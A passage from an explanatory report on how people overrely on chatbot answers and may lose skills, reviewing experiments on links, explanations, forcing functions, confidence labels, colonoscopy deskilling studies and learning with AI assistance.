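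Links can make an answer more credible even when nobody reads them. People rated the justification for Theta's wrong answers at 2.8 out of 7 without links or an explanation, and at 3.9 when links were added, although the linked pages mostly didn't support the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, and that five citations didn't raise trust further. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so readers notice some bad links. A developer should still test how users respond to plausible links that don't support the claim, because those are the most likely to deceive them.

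The best aid depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Theta was wrong half the time, and people answered correctly most often with sources alone (52.6%, against 51.5% with sources and an explanation). If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer 74% correctly with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. The explanation would help by persuading people to accept surprising but correct answers, though they would also accept about one more wrong answer per 100 questions.

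An explanation can also reveal an error. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

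Asking the chatbot to check itself rarely changed people's answers. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT with suggested follow-ups, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often (19 cases) than it fell (8).

### When an explanation saves work

Explanations have been better at reducing overreliance when they make checking an answer much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the effort of working alone and the ease of accepting the advice. If following the explanation takes about as long as solving the problem, many people will accept the advice without checking it.

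In a series of experiments, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the 340 people in the first experiment, the AI also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong advice. On the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because tracing a line is far quicker than solving a maze of that size. Later experiments in the series found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to follow.

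The maze result is difficult to extend to chatbots because a user can check a route through a maze just by looking at it. A route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, and any crossing is easy to see. A chatbot's paragraph about Brazil could contain invented population figures, and the user would have to consult another source to find out. The maze result therefore supports explanations that make errors visible, such as a calculation with every step set out, code with a test that the user can run, or the exact passage from a source beside the claim that relies on it. It lends little support to having a chatbot give its reasons in prose.

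### Making people think first

A product can make answers harder to accept quickly instead of making them easier to check. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of presenting AI advice. In one, people answered before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they had to click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.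 Results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the table combines them.

| First choice only | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On this measure, forced thinking clearly reduced overreliance, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI on the questions the AI got wrong. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

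Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost roughly as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. Judging from the averages, forced thinking lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by about four points. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, but it is a good reason not to delay every answer from an accurate chatbot. A 30-second wait on each of 100 questions would also add 50 minutes.

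People found the forcing designs more complex. Only the half of participants who most enjoy demanding thought liked them significantly less, so the common summary that people like them less needs qualifying. That half rated their willingness to use the system often at 3.44 out of 5 with the forcing designs and 3.75 with the ordinary ones. They also benefited most from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, the other half got better at finding the right ingredient but did not improve significantly on the complete decision. They liked the forcing designs about as much as the ordinary ones.

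Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three such designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause gives people time to think, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack, and they may use the time for something else. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest interventions only for the small share of decisions they are likely to improve.

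### Confidence labels and source icons

Many designers would prefer a simpler aid, such as a label showing how confident the chatbot is. *When Should I Trust This?* describes a test of such indicators in which 5,151 Americans each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

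On a five-point scale, people rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.63. They rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 and those labeled low confidence 3.62. The labels therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answers were right, and their effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg for a drug usually started at 100 mg, and a high-confidence label would have made that answer a little more believable.

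These effects are small, and accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between indicators. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell most when a wrong answer was marked high-confidence, which gives developers a commercial reason to err towards caution.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest why confidence labels may mislead. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or as how closely it followed its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A user who thinks this will check less because of the label. Like hedges, labels help only if they appear on the right answers, and they have the added problem that a number looks like a measurement.

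The experiment measured participants' beliefs about a screenshot. They didn't have to act on the answer and couldn't open the source icons, so the experiment couldn't test the main benefit of sources. The interviews suggest showing an excerpt from the source within the chat. People preferred this because it took less effort than opening a page and showed which part of the source supported the claim. One said they probably wouldn't click a link if they were in a rush.

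### Search beside the chat

A search button lets people find evidence not selected by the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues put one next to every answer in their experiment, but overreliance persisted. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot's answers included working links, but these accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary pages people visited.

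The researchers suspect that using ordinary web search did not predict accuracy because people saw the chatbot's answer first, looked for pages that agreed with it, and stopped at the first one they found. The questions also made search look worse than it usually is. For each question, the planted error was the most common wrong answer the researchers had found in search results, so a quick search was likely to confirm it. Search would probably be better at catching an invented court case, because no legal database contains it.

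People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The difference may therefore reflect who chooses to consult a second AI, and the experiment doesn't show that consulting one improves an answer. People who trusted chatbots most tended to ask the same chatbot their follow-up questions, which is the least independent way to check an answer.

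Everyone in the experiment had the search button, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it. The button is worth offering simply because users lose nothing by ignoring it. But employers shouldn't count it as a safeguard unless they have records of people using it to check the answers that matter.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

Aids like these are meant to help people notice errors, but people also have to act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured these two steps separately. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. They then saw an AI judge's ratings and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had shifted some of the AI's ratings by two points or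 more, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI rating without changing their own.

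The experts failed to flag more than half of the planted errors, but of the 312 ratings they made alongside such errors, only about 11 moved towards the error. They had already given a rating of their own, so when the AI was wrong, leaving that rating unchanged was usually the right thing to do. The best argument for having people commit to an answer first is that it protects them even from mistakes they don't notice.

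The drawback is that people also keep their own mistakes. The AI judge caught a video's false statement about when DNA replicates during cell division, which all 12 experts had accepted. Across the unaltered ratings, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's view. Some of that improvement may come from practice, since no group rated the videos twice without AI.

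Most chatbot users who reject the chatbot's answer have no earlier answer to return to. They have to find a better one themselves, and often they can't. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong and people had to think first, 26% of complete decisions followed the AI, 9% were right, and 65% contained some other mistake. A product that encourages doubt should therefore also give people a way to resolve it, such as asking a colleague who can answer the question.

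Suppose a firm's staff flag doubtful answers at the rates in the video study, and 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Per 1,000 answers, they would flag 22 of the 50 errors and 95 correct answers. A specialist could then review 117 answers instead of 1,000, and about one in five of the flagged answers would be wrong. But the 883 unflagged answers would still contain 28 errors.

### Which aid to choose

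The choice depends mainly on what an error would cost and whether the user could recognise one.

| | User can check quickly | User can check, but it takes real work | User can't judge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs little | Link to the source | Link, with the key passage if it is cheap to provide | A pointer to someone who would know |
| An error costs a lot | Exact passage beside every claim, and a check of each one | The user's own answer first, then the passage, then a second reviewer for doubtful points | Approval by a qualified person before anyone acts |

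Designers should first make answers easier to check, because that takes users the least effort and also helps those who already check. The next step is requiring users to think before they see the answer, but only where errors could do serious harm and the user knows enough to form a view. Asking a patient to guess a drug dose before seeing the chatbot's figure only gives them a guess to defend, so referring them to a pharmacist is more useful. Confidence labels should come last, and only after the company has measured that they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. None of these experiments tested the full sequence, so this recommendation rests on combining results from puzzles, meals and trivia questions.

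### A brief with ten citations

A chatbot drafts a brief that cites ten cases. One is invented, and two are real but don't support the brief's point. The lawyer doesn't know this. The times below are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison clear.

The first checking aid is a link to each case in a legal database. Opening a link takes 1 minute and shows whether the case exists. Reading a real case closely enough to tell if it supports the brief takes another 10 minutes.

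The second aid shows the relevant passage of the judgment beside each citation. Software copies the passage from the database, so the chatbot can't invent it, and an invented case has no passage. Comparing the passage with the brief takes 3 minutes and reveals a misdescribed case four times out of five. The check can fail when a passage seems to support the brief but comes from a dissenting judge or summarises the losing side's argument.

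| What the lawyer does | Minutes | Errors that escape, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a quarter of the links and reads none of the cases | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Opens every link and reads two cases | 30 | 1.6 |
| Compares every passage | 30 | 0.4 |
| Opens every link and reads every case | 100 | 0 |

The first row is close to how often people opened sources in the experiment with Theta. A half-hour check misses about a quarter as many errors with passages as with links. Links mainly help people catch invented cases, but someone has to read what the court wrote to catch misdescribed ones, like those in the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

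For some briefs, though, reading every case is better than comparing passages. It takes 70 minutes longer and prevents another 0.4 errors, or 175 minutes per error prevented. If a missed error wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, the lawyer should read all the cases. For an internal memo, where a mistake might take an hour to correct, comparing the passages is enough.

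## Finding out whether people are losing skills

Aids for checking a chatbot's answers work only if users can judge what they are shown. A lawyer who reads the passage beside a citation, for example, still has to recognise when it comes from a dissenting judge. If using a chatbot weakens that ability, people will catch fewer errors even if they check as often as before.

An employer who takes the chatbot away for a day and sees worse work can't tell which of three effects is responsible. Experienced people may have lost skills, or beginners may have learned less because they used the chatbot. OpenAI raised both of these harms in its GPT-4 system card. The third possibility is that people still have the ability but try less hard or give up sooner when they have to work alone.

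### What a test has to include

| | Who takes part | What the researcher compares | What points to this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | People who can already do the task | Results without AI before and after months of use, alongside similar people who had no AI | Results stay low even when right answers are well paid |
| Impaired learning | Beginners | Results without AI after learning with it or without it | The gap is still there weeks later |
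| Reduced effort | Anyone | Time spent and tasks abandoned when working without AI | Results recover when right answers are well paid |

Suppose a law firm asks 40 experienced lawyers to find 20 errors planted in a brief, without using AI. Half of them, chosen at random, then use a chatbot for six months, and all 40 check a second brief the same way. The chatbot users find an average of 14 errors the first time and 13 the second. The others improve from 14 to 15 because they now know what kind of test to expect. The chatbot users therefore find about two fewer errors than they would have without the chatbot. Without the second group, the firm would see a drop of only one error and underestimate the effect. If the second brief were harder than the first, the firm could overestimate the effect instead.

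A second test some weeks after the first shows whether a difference in skill lasts. A quiz straight after a lesson measures what people remember for a few minutes, and they will forget some of that within a month whether or not they used AI. People may also do worse on their first day without a chatbot because they are out of the habit of working alone, and then improve once they readjust.

### Why good work with AI is not evidence of skill

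Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a worker corrects half of its errors, so the finished work is 95% right. A new model then raises the chatbot's accuracy to 95%, but the worker stops catching errors. The finished work is still 95% right, so a manager who looks only at that will not notice the worker's decline. The decline shows when the chatbot is unavailable, or when the worker gives it a task on which it is much less accurate.

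AI can also make people look able to do things they never learned. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants' extra ability disappeared when they lost access to it. The consultants had not lost a skill, but their work with AI gave a false impression of what they could supervise or correct on their own.

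### Skill loss: the colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine, and the AI involved was not a chatbot. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI that marks possible growths on the live video. It was active only on some dates, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

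The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% of the 648 examinations doctors did without the AI in the three months afterwards. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), though the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres.

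#### Objections to the study

All the doctors got the AI at about the same time, so the study has no control group, and anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers could not adjust for information missing from the records, such as the reason for the examination, which was absent for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second.

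Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. But the extra patients took places that screening patients would otherwise have had, so the doctors may not have been busier overall. The suspension gives more reason to suspect that the two groups of patients differed than that the doctors were overworked.

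A less noticed result of the study supports this suspicion. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with the AI, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Still, either the AI made up for only about half of a real loss of skill, or something unrelated to skill lowered detection in all examinations, with or without the AI.

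*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, reports that critics also find the study's other measures hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.07), or about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the main measure. Advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, reassuringly stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a 20% fall.

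The small number of doctors is a more serious problem. When Budzyń and colleagues split them by sex, the rate had fallen from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The men's fall could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. The difference may have nothing to do with sex. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which more ordinary results tend to follow unusually high ones.

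Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so the doctors may have just looked less carefully. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. In one of the letters the journal published in response, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or misleading.

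In reply to the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

#### Later studies of doctors

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period when they had AI. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

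| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The AI did not significantly change their results even while they had it, so they may have mostly ignored it and kept practising as before. The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI, but their final stage came on average about two years into the study, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. This study had no control group either.

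The two studies may not conflict. When the Polish doctors did the examinations without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary. A temporary decline would fit a change of habit or effort better than a lost skill. The Norwegian study also excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline that affected only those.

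A three-year study of 53 doctors gives further reason for doubt. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. As in Norway, years of extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

#### What this means for chatbots

All of these doctors used software that marks a spot on a screen, whereas someone who gets a draft contract from a chatbot stops practising other skills, such as planning an argument and deciding what matters. Aviation may be a better guide, because the skills pilots lose are closer to those needed to check a chatbot's work. Margondai and colleagues describe research in which automation weakened pilots' ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, but left their manual skills largely intact. Budzyń and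 colleagues, however, cite a study in which manual skills declined as well.

The evidence that chatbots cause skill loss is weak so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI. None of the studies described here tested experienced chatbot users' skills without AI, both before and after months of use, and compared the results with a control group's. Skill loss is still plausible because skills fade without practice, but nobody yet has a reliable figure for how much skill chatbot users lose or how quickly.

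### Impaired learning: developers, pupils and puzzles

Impaired learning is easier to study than skill loss, because a researcher can teach something new in an hour. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

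Anthropic's summary of the study gives average quiz scores of 50% for the developers with AI and 67% for those without (p = 0.01). The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

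The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. If so, using the chatbot deprived people of practice that would have helped them catch its mistakes. Shen did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so the result does not suit its commercial interests.

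In the first two pilots of Shen and Tamkin's study, 25% to 35% of participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to confirm that participants followed the rules. In an unsupervised online test like this, some people in the no-AI group may use AI, which would usually make the effect look smaller.

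#### Scores by style of use

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What people did with the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
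| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, close to the average for the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. These averages don't show that AI is harmless to people who ask it for explanations, because the developers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Comparing the better half of the AI users with the whole group without AI is also unfair, because the better half of that group must have scored above the group's average too. The groups are very small, and the highest score comes from two people. To find out whether asking for explanations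 protects learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

Bastani and colleagues come closer to this in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), a randomised study of school mathematics. According to a summary in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), high-school students who practised with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor to support students' own work reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Because the researchers decided which version students got, the study is better evidence than the developers' quiz scores that a chatbot's design affects how much people learn.

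#### Changing the price of help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how much it cost to ask for help. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The helper was a simulation, not a chatbot, and each request always revealed the correct position of one object.

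| | No help | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Points lost per request (a solved puzzle earned 1) | – | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correctly placed objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle at the end | 92 | 87 | 112 |

People improved least when help was cheap, as one would expect if help gets in the way of learning. But the difference from the group without help met only a lenient standard of evidence (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test), as did the difference in the number of requests. All three groups were equally accurate at the end. The clearest result is that people who had been offered cheap help solved the puzzles more slowly afterwards, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

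Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on another comparison, in which people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute at the end, against 3.86 for those who had not. This is weaker evidence, because people who don't ask for help are probably better at the puzzles anyway. Of the 82 people who could ask, 33 never did, and the researchers grouped them with the people who had no help available.

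The researchers also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working on their own before asking for help. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability. This fits the pattern among the developers, but again people chose how to work. For an employer, the most useful finding may be that forecasts based on the middle stage, when help was available, overestimated how well people who had used help would later do alone, and underestimated the others.

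#### When AI does not impair learning

AI does not always get in the way of learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI, and those trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. The evidence is weak because the study included only six doctors and did not assign them at random. But a tool that marks a growth shows trainees what to look for and leaves the decision to them, whereas a chatbot that writes a trainee's code does the part the trainee needed to practise. Trials of AI tutors in 2026 found both gains and losses.

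The case for impaired learning is still the strongest of the three. Randomised studies of programming and school mathematics both found that people learned less when a chatbot could do the work for them. It is less clear how long the harm lasts, since Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within minutes. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had lasting deficits, so the effect probably doesn't always vanish after a day. These studies don't show that chatbots impair learning regardless of how people use them.

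### Reduced effort: giving up after ten minutes of help

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether a short period of AI help makes people give up sooner. In the first, participants recruited online had 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-5 that already had the answers, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. Each experiment took participants about 13 to 15 minutes.

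| Last three problems, without AI | People analysed | Right, after using AI | Right, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI got significantly fewer answers right. The first experiment exaggerates the gap, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who was bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the chatbot. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, which left a stronger comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the chatbot was available and based the exclusions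 on those results. The gap in right answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

The gap in skipping also shrank, from nine points to three, and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The gap was significant in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skipped. The effect on right answers is therefore more reliable than the effect on skipping.

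Skipping also explains at most about half of the fall in right answers in each experiment, even assuming people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers. People without AI had just worked through a dozen fraction problems and seen the solutions to those they got wrong, so they were better prepared for the last three. Some of what looks like reduced effort may therefore be missed practice, which is closer to impaired learning.

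#### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They got 65% of the final problems right and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm is concentrated among people who ask for answers, but note that this comparison can't establish cause.

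The 37 people who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it got 89% right, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. The chatbot is unlikely to have taught fractions to people who didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The groups didn't differ significantly on the three easy problems at the beginning, but so few easy problems are a poor measure of ability. Similar initial differences could explain much of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

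#### How much the experiments support

The experiments moderately support the idea that people try less hard just after losing a chatbot. Participants lost nothing by skipping, whereas a lawyer with a deadline can't skip half a brief. The researchers also removed the chatbot without warning, which may have annoyed people. In the second experiment, they took a panel of worked solutions away from the other group, but that is hardly comparable to losing an assistant that answers everything. Nobody tested participants again an hour or a day later, so the effect may have worn off by the end of the session.

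The effect is also small enough to be hard to detect in a workplace test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in right answers as small as the one in the second experiment, an employer would need about 390 people in each group. With the 40 lawyers in the earlier example, the test would be likely to detect only a difference more than four times as large. If a small firm tests its staff and finds no effect, there may still be one.

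### Surveys, correlations and brain recordings

Some of the most widely discussed evidence on AI and thinking can't separate the three effects. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, people who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This is useful evidence about how people believe they work, but the survey didn't test what anyone could do without AI. People also probably have most confidence in AI on easy or routine tasks, where less thought is appropriate.

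Gerlich (2025) measured critical thinking and found that people who used AI tools more did worse, especially the youngest. The analysis suggests that they did worse because they left more of their thinking to the tools. The correlation could arise because AI weakens critical thinking, or because people who find critical thinking difficult turn to AI more often. Following the same people over time would show which came first, and randomly giving some of them AI would be an even better test.

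An MIT study (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) used scalp electrodes to measure brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the chatbot group. In the first session, 83% of that group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues consider the study suggestive at most, because it is small and a published critique by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) identified problems in its analysis and reporting.

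Even if the recordings are accurate, they show only that people did less mental work while a chatbot was helping them, as one would expect. They don't show that the brain had lost any capacity. People's failure to quote their essays is better evidence that they hadn't taken in the text, and so probably hadn't checked it. But people also remember their own sentences better than someone else's, so a fairer comparison would be with people who had received an essay from a human assistant.

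Self-rated confidence is even weaker evidence of skill loss. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, while people became less confident that they could prove their answers to harder problems were correct. Only 21 to 36 people took part each time, and they were not all the same people. The researchers had no control group and did no significance tests. Falling confidence also isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people who discover that they can't verify a chatbot's answer may be more careful with the next one.

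Margondai and colleagues compare this evidence with studies of earlier tools. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' skills. Another review, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among people who used more technology. This result has the same weakness as Gerlich's, because people whose minds are already failing may stop using technology. The calculator studies are harder to dismiss, but a calculator user still has to decide what to calculate and what the result means. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be different because it also composes thoughts for the user, though they regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

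## Keeping the skills that checking needs

Skill loss and unnoticed errors can make each other worse. People need to know a subject to catch a chatbot's mistakes in it, and they keep that knowledge through practice, which they lose when a reliable chatbot does the work for them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in joint work with AI, describes people who hand over complex reasoning, lose expertise, and become passive supervisors who can no longer spot anomalies or challenge the AI.

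Lijo's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier example, a chatbot makes an error in 10% of drafts, and a user who checks each draft for 12.3 minutes misses about 8.5 errors per 1,000 drafts. If the user's skill fades until finding an error takes 10 minutes on average instead of 5, they miss 29 errors with the same checking time. The user now finds about 71 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of about 92, so the chatbot seems to have improved, which gives the user a reason to check even less. A user who noticed their own decline would check each draft for nearly 18 minutes and miss 17 errors.

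Some evidence supports separate links in this loop. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers' scores suffered most on questions about finding errors. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. Confirming the whole loop would take a study that tracks the same people's practice, unaided skill and missed errors for months.

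### How much practice keeps a skill steady

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a worker who is less skilled than the AI but has to take over when it fails. The employer chooses the share of cases, h, in which the worker takes an active part. The worker learns from the cases they work on in which the AI fails, so learning is proportional to f × p × h, where f is the rate of learning from a failure and p is the AI's failure rate. Skill fades on the cases left to the AI, so forgetting is proportional to g × (1 − h), where g is the rate of forgetting. Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

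h = g/(fp + g)

If people learn and forget at the same rate (g = f), the worker has to work through 91% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The more reliable the AI is, the more practice the worker needs, because failures become rarer while forgetting continues. But the employer has less incentive to provide that practice, since a worker who seldom has to take over is worth less as a fallback.

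Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, puts rough values into the formula and gets 92% for radiology and 75% for software development. Bauer chose the rates to fit published evidence, including the disputed colonoscopy study, and doesn't present them as estimates.

#### Whether only failures teach

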